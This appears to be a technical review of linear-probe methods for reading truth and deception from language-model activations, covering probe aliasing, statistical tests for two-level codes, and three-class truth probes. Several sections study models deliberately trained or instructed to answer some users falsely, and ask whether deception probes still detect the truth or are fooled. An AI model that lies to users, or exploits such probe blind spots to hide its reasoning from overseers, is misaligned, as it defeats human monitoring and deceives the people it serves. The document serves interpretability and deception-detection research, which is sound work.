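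| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | In ally-only training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | no |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | no |

In the first two rows, the bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe on ally trials gives the same probe whichever label is used. In the last two rows, the labels are opposites, so if that probe has an AUROC of A for the bit on rival trials, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − A.

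The model answers with a single letter, and each prompt uses a new pair of letters to stand for 0 and 1. With a fixed pair, a probe could learn which letter the model was about to write rather than whether the answer was 0 or 1.

For the main test, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. The probes read the activation from which the model predicts its answer. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the bit on new rival trials, averaged across three separately trained copies of the model. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still linearly decodable, although the first probe's score alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

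The mixed-trained probe is not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The cosine between their directions at the final layer was 0.53 (about 58 degrees), whereas a reversal would give −1. The bit is also the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so the activations must represent it to some extent separately from those two features.

The ally-trained probe did well on rival trials until the middle of the network. In one copy of the model, its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. This suggests that the probe tracked the stated bit in earlier layers and the upcoming answer in later ones. The experiment can't distinguish the answer the game prescribes from the one the model gives, because this model always gave rivals the prescribed answer.

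A probe can succeed despite aliasing. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit on rival trials, even though the training labels had the same ambiguity.

### What the mixed-trained probe reads

The score of 1.000 has two main limitations. The mixed-trained probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained one about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers. The system prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may be reading information copied from the prompt into the activations. In that case, the score would show only that the model retains what the context asserts, not that it has formed its own view.

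In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit. A prompt might give the lengths of two queues and set the bit to 1 if the first is shorter. Other prompts reverse the comparison, so the model needs both the numbers and the rule. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-trained probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and scored 1.000 from layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit directly, the probe could read it by layer 4, so the delay is evidence against simple copying. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

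However, this model deceived rivals only about half the time, and three attempts to reward-train a model to play this version properly failed. The mixed-trained direction for stated bits didn't reliably carry over to inferred bits either, with an AUROC as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model. Mixed training had separated the bit from the prescribed answer but hadn't produced a general truth direction.

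Jayabahu then steered the models along the mixed-trained direction on rival trials. Doses of up to 8.6 per cent of the activations' typical length had no effect on the reward-trained Gemma model. As Jayabahu points out, this model gave no truthful answers before steering, so the test could have detected only an increase. The instructed Gemma model answered about 20 per cent of rivals truthfully before steering, so its rate could have risen or fallen. It stayed between 21.4 and 22.6 per cent over an eightfold range of doses.

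Much larger doses, up to 1.37 times the typical length, had some effect. On trials where the bit was 1, steering the instructed model along the mixed-trained direction moved its rate of truthful answers between 36.5 and 52.4 per cent, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16.1 and 92.9 per cent. The mixed-trained direction detected the bit better but affected the answer less, as one would expect if the ally-trained direction lies closer to the model's output. Even the larger effect doesn't show that the model uses a truth feature, because pushing every trial the same way could bias the model towards answering "1".

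### Refitting or freezing the probe

If a researcher trains a new probe for each context, a difference in scores between contexts may come from the probes and not from the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes trained only on ally trials, with a new probe for each wording, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A probe trained on one wording and applied unchanged to the other 14 scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

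For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so accuracy within the training context did not reveal this difference. Freezing a probe keeps the measurement fixed, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the original training data, and a frozen probe can miss information that has moved to another direction.

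### A frozen probe during a conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer in each conversation and applied it unchanged to the second. The model first answers a short factual question, and the probe learns to predict from the activations over that answer whether it is correct. The user then asks again, agrees, suggests a wrong answer or supplies the right one, and the model answers a second time.

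On 200 trivia questions, the probe's average output for Qwen2.5-7B rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. It rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. In a follow-up analysis, it fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. The output of a probe for factual correctness should not have risen when the model kept a wrong answer. Tran concludes that in this model the output tracks the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

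Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because the largest rise came when the model abandoned its first answer. Correctness still seems to contribute. On questions the probe had not seen, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 on the first turn to 0.649 after the user argued for a wrong answer, but it stayed above chance.

The first set of figures also has a weakness, because the probe was tested on the same questions it was trained on. With so few questions, it separated right from wrong first answers perfectly, as expected. Wrong answers therefore started with outputs near 0, so almost any change in the activations would tend to raise them. Tran later retrained the probe in five rounds, each time testing it only on questions left out of training. When the user asked again, the probe's output still rose by 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.39) for wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B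 kept, and by 0.20 for those that Llama-3-8B kept.

The pattern did not hold in four other models. The change was negative for Mistral and Phi-4 and close to zero for Qwen2-7B. For Qwen2.5-14B, the sign of the change depended on whether the user asked again or agreed. The results suggest that the probe measures commitment to an answer in Qwen2.5-7B, and perhaps in Llama-3-8B, but they are correlational because Tran did not alter the activations.

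### Models trained on different worlds

Changing the training data instead of the prompt tests whether a probe follows the facts or what the model has learned. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents. The sets describe the same tasks, but each gives a different main reason why people use AI assistants: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves legitimately, or just to finish the task.

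They trained a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations together with their negations, in line with the two-direction account in *Truth is Universal*. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned models. In each model, readouts were higher for claims from its own invented world than for claims from the other three worlds, and the result held when they negated the claims.

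The main reasons given in the four worlds can't all be correct, so a probe that detected objective fact should not have favoured a different one in each model. The results are consistent with the probe detecting what each model has learned to treat as true. The probe was trained on statements about geography and vocabulary, so it can't have learned the new claims from its labels.

Fine-tuning also makes the claims more familiar, which might raise the output of a probe that tracks probable text. The negation test counts against this explanation, since a claim and its negation share nearly all their words. The probe could still be tracking what is generally accepted rather than what is true, because the fine-tuning documents present each world's claim as an established finding or take it for granted. It could also be tracking what a model is disposed to assert, since the fine-tuned models endorsed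 their world's claims when asked.

### Balanced designs

A probe's training data can separate these readings only if it includes cases where they disagree. For example, a statement can be true or false, the preceding passage can assert or deny it, and the instruction can ask for an honest answer or a lie. A balanced dataset includes all eight combinations equally often. Four of the eight can be enough to make truth uncorrelated with each of the other two variables, but truth may then equal their exclusive-or, which a linear probe can sometimes detect.

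Partial agreement also causes trouble. Some deception probes train on matched prompts with an honest or a deceptive instruction, using the instruction as the label. Jayabahu calculates how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied, on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

γ = ½ × [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

Here d_h and d_d are the rates at which the model lies under the honest and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 per cent of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. If a model always obeys, γ is 1 and no amount of such data can separate lying from having been told to lie. Getting 25 cases where the model disobeys takes about 500 trials when γ is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99.

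The outputs must be balanced too, which is why the game redraws its letters. Researchers should also report behaviour separately for each true value. A model that always answers "1" to rivals deceives them on about half the trials, so it looks like an occasional liar if only the overall rate is reported.

Common opinion is harder to balance because doing so requires both widespread misconceptions and little-known truths, and the researcher must separately establish which of them the model has learned. Deception also poses a practical difficulty because mixed training needs examples already labelled as deceptive, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

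## The distribution of probe readouts

Even if a probe tracks only truth, the model may represent truth in degrees rather than at two levels. The direct way to check for two levels is to collect the probe's readouts for many statements and see whether they form two clusters with few values in between. Accuracy can't replace this check, because a probe can classify every statement correctly without its readouts forming two clusters, and the clusters can be present even when accuracy is mediocre.

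### Why accuracy can't settle the question

A probe can be perfectly accurate without a gap between the levels. In the conjunction example, a probe made no errors on a single feature whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, including near the threshold.

Suppose that the model uses two levels, blurred by noise from other features. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation at both levels, and that the levels are d standard deviations apart. If half the statements are true, the best threshold lies halfway between the levels. The probe then misclassifies a statement only when noise pushes its readout more than d/2 standard deviations toward the other level, so its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

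The histogram of all the readouts follows the average of two bell curves. With the midpoint at 0 and φ for the standard bell curve, its height is

f(x) = ½φ(x − d/2) + ½φ(x + d/2)

Since φ″(x) = (x² − 1)φ(x), the curvature at the midpoint is

f″(0) = (d²/4 − 1) × φ(d/2)

This is negative when d is below 2, so the midpoint is the top of a single hump, and positive when d is above 2, so the midpoint is a dip between two peaks.

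| Distance between levels, d | Accuracy | AUROC | Number of peaks | Height at midpoint, relative to the highest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | one | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | one | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | two | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.00 | two | 27% |

A probe with 80 per cent accuracy could therefore be reading a strictly two-level code, even though its histogram has only one peak. If one cluster is much larger than the other, they must be even further apart to produce two peaks, because the tail of the large cluster can hide the peak of the small one. If 84 per cent of the readouts are in one cluster and 16 per cent in the other, two peaks appear only when d exceeds about 3.1.

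### How false peaks arise

A histogram can also have two peaks when the code is graded. One cause is plotting the sigmoid outputs instead of the raw readouts. Suppose the readouts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After the sigmoid, the histogram has a peak at each end, with 46 per cent of the values below 0.1 or above 0.9 and only 11 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6.

If a probe's readouts follow a normal distribution centred on 0, a sigmoid turns them into probabilities with two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the readouts is greater than √2, or about 1.4. Scaling up the probe's weights w and bias b can raise the standard deviation above that threshold. Contrast-consistent search makes two peaks more likely, since its loss includes a term that favours probabilities near 0 or 1.

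A histogram of readouts can also have two peaks because the researcher plotted the same statements used to fit the probe. When there are fewer training statements than activation dimensions, a probe can give each statement a readout of exactly 1 or −1, however they are labeled. The histogram then consists of two spikes, an effect statisticians call data piling.

A difference-in-means probe can also make training data look clustered when it isn't, though it does not put all the readouts at two points. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 5,120 dimensions, and random labels put 142 statements in each class. The two class means then differ by chance, with a variance of 2/142 in each dimension, so the distance between them is about √(5,120 × 2/142), or 8.5. The training readouts therefore form two clusters 8.5 standard deviations apart, although the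 same direction would not separate the classes at all on new statements. The effect is weaker in real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions. In either case, plotting only held-out statements avoids the problem.

The choice of statements can also remove the middle of the distribution. Suppose the readouts on all kinds of statements would spread evenly from −3 to 3, but the dataset contains only famous facts, with readouts above 2, and blatant errors, with readouts below −2. The histogram will have a gap from −2 to 2 because of the dataset, not the model. Simple, uncontroversial statements, like those Marks and Tegmark used, are a sensible choice for finding a truth direction, but two clusters on such statements are weak evidence that the model uses two levels for statements in general.

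### Testing for two peaks or two components

Histograms are easy to misread, so researchers also use statistical tests. Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak without assuming a particular shape. It starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of readouts below each value. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, while a second peak makes it steepen again.

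The dip test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to that of the data. The dip statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the readouts lie at one point and half at another, and it is close to 0 for a large sample with a single peak. Researchers judge significance by comparing the statistic with its values for random samples from a uniform distribution. The test usually misses a two-level code whose levels are less than two standard deviations apart, because such a code produces only one peak.

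Mixture comparison can detect clusters that overlap this much. The researcher fits the readouts first with one normal distribution and then with a weighted sum of two, and compares the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of readouts, L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A single normal distribution has two parameters, its mean and standard deviation. A mixture of two normal distributions has five: two means, two standard deviations, and the share of readouts in the first component. With 2,000 readouts, the three extra parameters add 3 × ln 2,000, or about 23, to the BIC, so the second component has to raise ln L by more than 11.4 to lower the BIC overall.

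If two normal distributions fit the readouts better than one, that shows only that a single normal distribution fits badly, as it also does when data are skewed or flat-topped. For 2,000 readouts spread evenly over an interval, two normal distributions outscore one by more than 200 points on average, even though the readouts have no gap and no second peak. A fairer test would compare the two-level model with several graded models of different shapes.

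### Graded readouts that pass for two states

Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, measured how often such comparisons go wrong. The test comes from brain research, where one theory predicts that the brain's response to a barely audible sound is all-or-none. In the language-model version, stimulus strength is the number of clues a text gives about an unnamed concept, from zero to eight, and the readout comes from a linear probe at one layer.

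Van Rooyen simulated the readouts instead of taking them from a model, so as to know whether those in each dataset were graded or came from two states. Each dataset had 64 concepts, with 168 trials per concept. The readouts were graded in 12,000 datasets and came from two states in another 600.

The original test compares two models. In the graded model, the readouts for each number of clues follow a single normal distribution, and the mean rises with the number of clues along an S-shaped curve that has the same threshold for all concepts. In the two-state model, each readout comes from either a low state or a high state, and the high state becomes more likely as the number of clues increases. Van Rooyen fitted both models to some of the concepts and measured how well they predicted the readouts for the rest.

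With the original pair of models, the test found two states in 989 of the 12,000 graded datasets. In 651 of these cases, the concepts differed in their thresholds. Suppose half the concepts need about two clues and the other half about six. At four clues, the first half have high readouts and the second half have low ones, so the readouts form two groups even though each concept's readout rises smoothly. A graded model with one shared threshold can't reproduce this pattern, but a two-state model can. In the other 338 cases, the concepts differed in how widely their readouts were scattered.

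Holding out data did not prevent these errors. Both models were wrong, and the two-state model predicted new concepts better only because the graded model was more wrong.

Van Rooyen then added graded models that let the threshold or the scatter vary between concepts, or allow skewed readouts, and also widened the range of two-state models. The table compares the resulting test with the two standard methods, which were applied separately to the readouts for two, three and four clues. A positive result for any of these numbers of clues counted as finding two states.

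| Method | Found two states in graded data (of 12,000) | Found two states in two-state data (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted comparison | 0 | 599 |
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
| Mixture comparison using BIC | 5,577 | 412 |

The dip test gave no false positives but missed 97 per cent of the two-state datasets, so in this setting a positive result is fairly convincing and a negative one is almost uninformative. The mixture comparison found two states in 69 per cent of the two-state datasets but also in 46 per cent of the graded ones, so its positive results are weak evidence.

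The adapted comparison's record is less impressive than it looks. Van Rooyen generated all the graded data from models that the comparison included, but real activations could be graded in a way that none of the comparison's models can represent. None of the results came close to the borderline, and the uncertainty intervals were too narrow in six of the twelve graded settings.

Pooling caused similar errors in a second set of simulations, which imitated brain recordings from groups of twenty people. In one graded setting, the mixture comparison selected two components in 90 of 100 datasets. This happened because the participants had different noise levels, and the sum of a narrow bell curve and a wide one isn't a bell curve. When van Rooyen divided each participant's readouts by that participant's own noise level, all 90 false alarms disappeared. The dip test didn't find two peaks in any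 of the two-state datasets in this set, because the fitted two-state models had put their levels only 1.2 to 1.5 noise standard deviations apart, too close to produce two peaks.

Datasets for truth probes similarly pool statements across topics and sentence forms. One topic may have higher readouts than another for reasons unrelated to truth, and *Truth is Universal* found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. A test for two levels should therefore examine each topic and sentence form separately, or use a graded model that allows for differences between them.

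### Commit-or-abstain readouts in Gemma 4

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a readout with two peaks in a real language model, although the readout concerns a decision and not the truth of a proposition. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each. A later prompt showed the model its own answer and asked whether to pass it on to the user or abstain, with a warning that some questions had no correct option. The model abstained on 15.3 per cent of the questions.

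Kumaran took the activation at the token immediately after the answer. The prompt contained the question, the options and the answer but did not mention abstaining. At each layer, one linear probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and another predicted whether the model would later abstain.

The abstention probe worked best at layer 38, where the readouts appeared to form two groups. The dip statistic was 0.13 (p < 10⁻⁶), and a mixture of two normal distributions fit better than a single one by 348 BIC points. The centres of the two components were 3.06 pooled standard deviations apart (the square root of the average of the two variances). The smaller component held 15.7 per cent of the trials, close to the abstention rate, and the centres nearly matched the average readouts for the two decisions. Kumaran describes the signal as near-categorical. The evidence for two groups was weaker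 in Gemma 3 27B, an older model, with a dip statistic of 0.051 and a separation of 2.19 pooled standard deviations.

The two groups do not correspond to right and wrong answers. Gemma 4 answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, and it abstained almost as often when its answer was right (14 per cent) as when it was wrong (17 per cent). The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the abstention probe, and the directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular. If these activations represent whether the answer is true, that is much harder to read from them than the coming decision, and Kumaran does not report two peaks in the correctness probe's readouts.

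The histogram may also exaggerate the separation between the peaks, because the probe was probably fitted to the plotted trials. Kumaran calculated the AUROC from held-out predictions, but describes the histogram as a projection of all 2,000 trials onto a single weight vector. Five-fold cross-validation would have produced five weight vectors, not one.

The published figures for Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. Two normal groups 3.06 pooled standard deviations apart would have an AUROC of Φ(3.06/√2), or 0.985, but the held-out AUROC was 0.94, which corresponds to a separation of only about 2.2. If both groups have the same spread, even 3.06 is just short of the roughly 3.1 needed for groups of 84 and 16 per cent to show two peaks. The two measures roughly agree for Gemma 3, where a separation of 2.19 implies an AUROC of 0.94 and the held-out value was 0.95.

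The dip statistic of 0.13 for Gemma 4 is also hard to explain. If the larger group has a single peak, replacing the smaller group with a very wide, flat distribution centred on that peak gives a distribution with one peak overall. This changes the cumulative curve by at most half the smaller group's share of 0.157, so the dip could be at most about 0.08. Either the larger group has more than one peak, or the published figure is wrong. Extra peaks could come from something unrelated to abstaining, such as which of the four options the model had just chosen.

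The close match between the smaller group and the abstention rate may also depend on the wording of the later prompt. Kumaran recorded the activations before the model received that prompt, so its wording can affect the abstention rate but not the activations. When Kumaran removed the warning, the models abstained less often overall, and GPT-4o's rate on the same kind of question fell from 72 to 35 per cent. If Gemma 4's two groups are real, it would be useful to test whether milder wording changes the decision mainly for trials near the boundary or throughout the smaller group.

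Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a different direction from the abstention probe's. This direction came from the difference between answers for which the model had stated high and low confidence, after removing the part it shared with a direction based on the model's answer probabilities. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This suggests that something related to stated confidence affects the decision to abstain, but it does not test whether the model uses the two groups in the histogram.

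### A jump in a graded code

A code can also combine graded variation with a jump between two categories. People show an equivalent effect, which psychologists call categorical perception. Two speech sounds a given distance apart seem more different when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they fall on the same side.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for this effect in how six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters represent numbers. The boundary was 10, where numbers change from one digit to two. Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into four sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages.

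Cacioli compared these distances with the predictions of two models. In the smooth model, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The second model adds a fixed jump of 1 if the numbers are on opposite sides of the boundary:

distance = |ln x − ln y| + 1 (if one number is below 10 and the other is not)

The smooth model predicts a distance of 0.11 between 9 and 10, and the jump model predicts 1.11. Both models predict 0.81 between 4 and 9, so under the jump model 9 is closer to 4 than to 10. Cacioli then checked how well each model ranked the actual distances.

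The jump model did better than the smooth model in every layer of the main analysis, which focused on the middle of each network, but the improvement was small. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the best rank correlation was 0.92 for the smooth model and 0.94 for the jump model. The gain was larger at the boundary between two- and three-digit numbers, where the best correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68.

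Most of the controls suggest that the jump is specific to the digit boundary. When Cacioli placed an imaginary boundary at 15, the smooth model fit better in all six language models. At 150, the jump model fit slightly better, but its advantage was far smaller than at 100. For temperatures in degrees Celsius, where the words "cold" and "hot" suggest a boundary at about 22, the smooth model fit better.

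The jump may therefore reflect how numbers are written more than any category the models have learned. In four of the six models, a number also takes one more token once it reaches 10. Llama-3 showed the jump without this change, so the extra token can't be the whole cause. When Cacioli asked the models to classify the numbers, only Gemma and Qwen placed the boundary at or near 10.

This code is not near-binary, because the numbers on each side of the boundary remain ordered by size and the step from 9 to 10 was only 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. A gap of that size could easily disappear in a histogram of noisy readouts. The study removed much of the noise by averaging over sentences, so it cannot show whether individual activations would form two clusters.

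The jump also had little influence on the model's answers in the layers where it was clearest. Cacioli shifted Llama-3-8B's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and measured how the model's confidence changed in its answer about which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16.

A truth code could have the same mixed form. Readouts might rise with the model's confidence that a statement is true, but also jump between "probably false" and "probably true". Neither a single bell curve nor two tight clusters would describe such a code well. The wording of the statements could also cause a jump. For example, if "not" appears mainly in a dataset's false statements, readouts could jump even if the model has no special boundary between true and false.

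### Features restricted to on or off

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader test, because researchers can restrict their features to two values and measure what is lost. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each active feature has a strength, which may be 0.3 on one token and 4 on another. A feature's strongest activations often share a clear theme, but its weak ones may not. One feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was active in the documentation text of Python code at the top 70 per cent of its strengths, but in many unrelated contexts at lower strengths.

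Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, therefore trained binary versions, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set their strengths to 1. Most of their experiments used a related kind of network, the skip-transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from its input. They measured how interpretable a feature was by having a language model explain it, then testing whether the explanation could be used to predict where the feature was active.

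Quirke and colleagues found that the binary features were, on average, at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones in every layer they tested, and often more so. But inserting the binary networks into SmolLM2-135M increased its errors in predicting the next token more than inserting the ordinary networks did. If all the model's features had been strictly on or off, and the networks had found them, discarding the features' strengths should have added very little error.

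The gain in interpretability also depended on how Quirke and colleagues averaged the scores. In the layer they examined most closely, the binary network had some features active on a very large share of tokens, in one case more than half, while no feature in the ordinary network was active on more than 10 per cent. These frequent features were hard to interpret, but a plain average gives them the same weight as any other feature. When each feature was weighted by how often it was active, the ordinary networks scored slightly higher than the binary ones. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information normally carried by weak activations had moved into the frequent features.

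The reversal did not occur in SmolLM2-1.7B, a larger model, although each network was trained only once. The binary features scored higher on both tests even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 and by 0.70 to 0.67. A separate test measured how well a few features can identify a concept. After further training of the networks, the binary features scored higher on this test than ordinary features in three of the four layers tested in SmolLM2-135M, for example by 67.8 to 60.4 per cent in layer 9. Knowing whether a feature is active can therefore be enough to recognise a concept, even if the model's predictions also depend on how strong the feature is.

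The evidence about propositions is indirect because the increase in prediction error comes from thousands of features together, and we can't tell from it whether a truth feature would need graded values. Some of the increase may also come from training difficulties, since most features in the binary autoencoders stopped working under the usual training method and the researchers had to switch to another. They propose that future networks combine the two types of feature, with the data determining the proportion of each.

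## Uncertain statements and statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes are trained on statements like "Paris is in France", whose truth value the model has almost certainly learned. Other statements are harder to fit into a near-binary code. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" has a truth value that no model can have learned. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" contains two invented names, so it arguably has no truth value at all. A graded code could give such statements intermediate values, but a two-level code would have to treat them as true or false unless the model represented its uncertainty in some other way.

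### Adding a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, distinguish three cases. A statement counts as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, and as false if what the model learned supports its negation strongly enough. If neither has enough support, the statement is "neither". They argue that binary probes wrongly assume that support for a statement and support for its negation always add up to 1. For example, if a city never appeared in a model's training data, a statement about that city and its negation may both have little support.

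They built three datasets of about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each, covering the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of nouns. About half the statements contain "not". For the statements that are neither true nor false, they generated names with a program that learns which groups of letters tend to follow each other in real names. They discarded names that appeared in a geographical database or closely resembled a Google result, which left 219 of 500 invented cities and 138 of 250 invented countries. They then paired the remaining names at random.

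These statements stand in for everything a model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say they still need to check whether models treat more natural cases of ignorance or ambiguity the same way.

### How sAwMIL learns from whole statements

Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), trains on the activations at every token of a statement instead of only the last. It combines three linear classifiers (is-true, is-false and is-neither), each separating one class from the other two. Training the is-true classifier takes three steps.

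1. The method fits a first classifier to whole statements. Every token of a false or "neither" statement should score −1 or less. A true statement with n tokens only needs an average score of (2 − n)/n, which is what it would have if one token scored 1 and the rest −1. For eight tokens, this is −0.75.
2. The method uses this classifier to score all the tokens in true statements. It labels the highest-scoring ones positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
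3. The method trains an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

The researcher marks the part of each training statement that completes the claim, so the method doesn't find on its own where in a statement its truth becomes readable. A final step converts the three classifiers' scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

### Where binary probes break down

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with binary probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used conformal prediction to give the binary probes a third label, "neither". This method finds one range of readouts compatible with "true" and another compatible with "false", set so that at least 90 per cent of true and false statements fall in the range for their correct label. A statement was labelled "neither" if its readout fell in both ranges or in none. If a probe separates true from false well,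 there is a gap between the ranges, and only statements whose readouts fall in that gap get the third label.

A difference-in-means probe on Llama-3-8B separated true and false city statements well. But most of the invented statements fell inside the probe's range for true statements or its range for false ones, so it labelled them true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe relies on a correlate of truth. Alternatively, the model itself may represent unfamiliar statements as either true or false, for example by representing as false everything it doesn't recognise as true. A probe that read this representation perfectly would also fail their test.

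Their overall comparison has a similar weakness. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Suppose a binary probe classified every true and false city statement correctly, but labelled half the invented ones true and half false. With the number of each kind of statement in the dataset, it would score only about 0.66. A probe can therefore score low because it lacks a third class, even if it tracks truth.

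sAwMIL averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on nouns when trained and tested on the same topic. It averaged between 0.62 and 0.90 on topics it had not been trained on. A three-class probe trained only on the last token performed about as well as sAwMIL when tested on that token, so the third class seems to account for most of the advantage over binary probes.

### A third level, a midpoint or a separate direction

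Accurately classifying statements as true, false or "neither" doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for "neither", because several arrangements of the activations would allow it. Suppose true statements lie at 1 on a line, false ones at −1 and "neither" statements at 0. A classifier could give the three labels scores of 4x, −4x and 2, where x is the position on the line. "Neither" would then have the highest score at 0 but not at either end, even though its score is always 2.

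The is-neither classifier on its own is more informative, because no single threshold can separate the middle of a line from both ends.

| Arrangement | Readouts of "neither" statements along the truth direction | Obscure but real facts | Can one linear classifier pick out "neither"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of a graded line | Around the middle | Fill the space between the middle and the ends | No |
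| Third level on the line | A tight cluster between the other two | Fall into one of three clusters | No |
| Separate direction | Anywhere | May vary along both directions | Yes |

The results for Llama-3-8B favour a separate direction for statements that are neither true nor false. Most invented city statements did not fall in the middle of the difference-in-means readouts. In example sentences, the is-neither classifier responded at the token that completed an invented claim.

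That direction may reflect unfamiliar names more than missing truth values. Two statements could test this. One would use invented names but have to be true, such as "Staakess is in Marbate or it is not". The other would use familiar words but be impossible for anyone to settle, such as the one about the number of stars. If the direction detects unfamiliar names, it should respond only to the first statement. If it detects missing support, it should respond only to the second.

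Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the is-true and is-false directions are not exact opposites, and conclude that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. But their training method would produce this result even if truth and falsehood were perfectly symmetrical. Both classifiers have to reject "neither" statements, and in sAwMIL both must also reject tokens that come before the end of the claim. They can therefore share a component c that marks a completed claim about familiar things. If the directions are c + t and c − t, where t is a symmetrical truth direction perpendicular to c, the cosine between them is

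(|c|² − |t|²) / (|c|² + |t|²)

If c is half as long as t, the cosine is −0.6, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. This could also explain why sAwMIL's directions were less opposed than those of the probe trained only on last tokens.

### The steering comparison

To test whether the directions affect the model's output, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed the end of each statement, leaving, for example, "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the activation at the last remaining token along the probe's direction, and then in the opposite direction. Each time, they measured the change in the log probability of the correct ending and of a random ending with the same number of tokens.

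Suppose the two shifts change the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.6 and −0.4, and that of the random ending by 0.2 and −0.1. The difference is 1.0 for "Latvia" and 0.3 for the random ending, so the effect specific to the correct ending is 0.7. They divided this effect by the unexplained variation in the measurements, took its absolute value and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives results for the larger of two doses, three standard deviations of the probe's scores.

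| Probe | Normalised effect | 95% interval | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, is-true | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Two-direction probe from *Truth is Universal* | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Last-token three-class probe, is-true | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The sAwMIL direction had almost three times the effect of difference-in-means, but its effect was only slightly larger than that of the two-direction probe, which had no third class. The comparison also did not include the is-neither direction, so it does not show whether models use a "neither" signal.

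The effects may not be specific to truth either. A direction that made any country name more likely would raise the probability of "Latvia" relative to a random ending, so a plausible false ending such as "Estonia" would be a better control. Because the measure ignores sign, a direction that consistently made the correct ending less likely would also score well.

### What a calibrated probability describes

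Researchers often interpret a probe's output as a degree of belief. They first need to calibrate it, so that about 80 per cent of the statements with an output of 0.8 are true. A common method is to fit a new sigmoid, σ(az + c), to the readouts z of labelled statements that were not used to train the probe. If a is positive, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the statements, so the AUROC stays the same.

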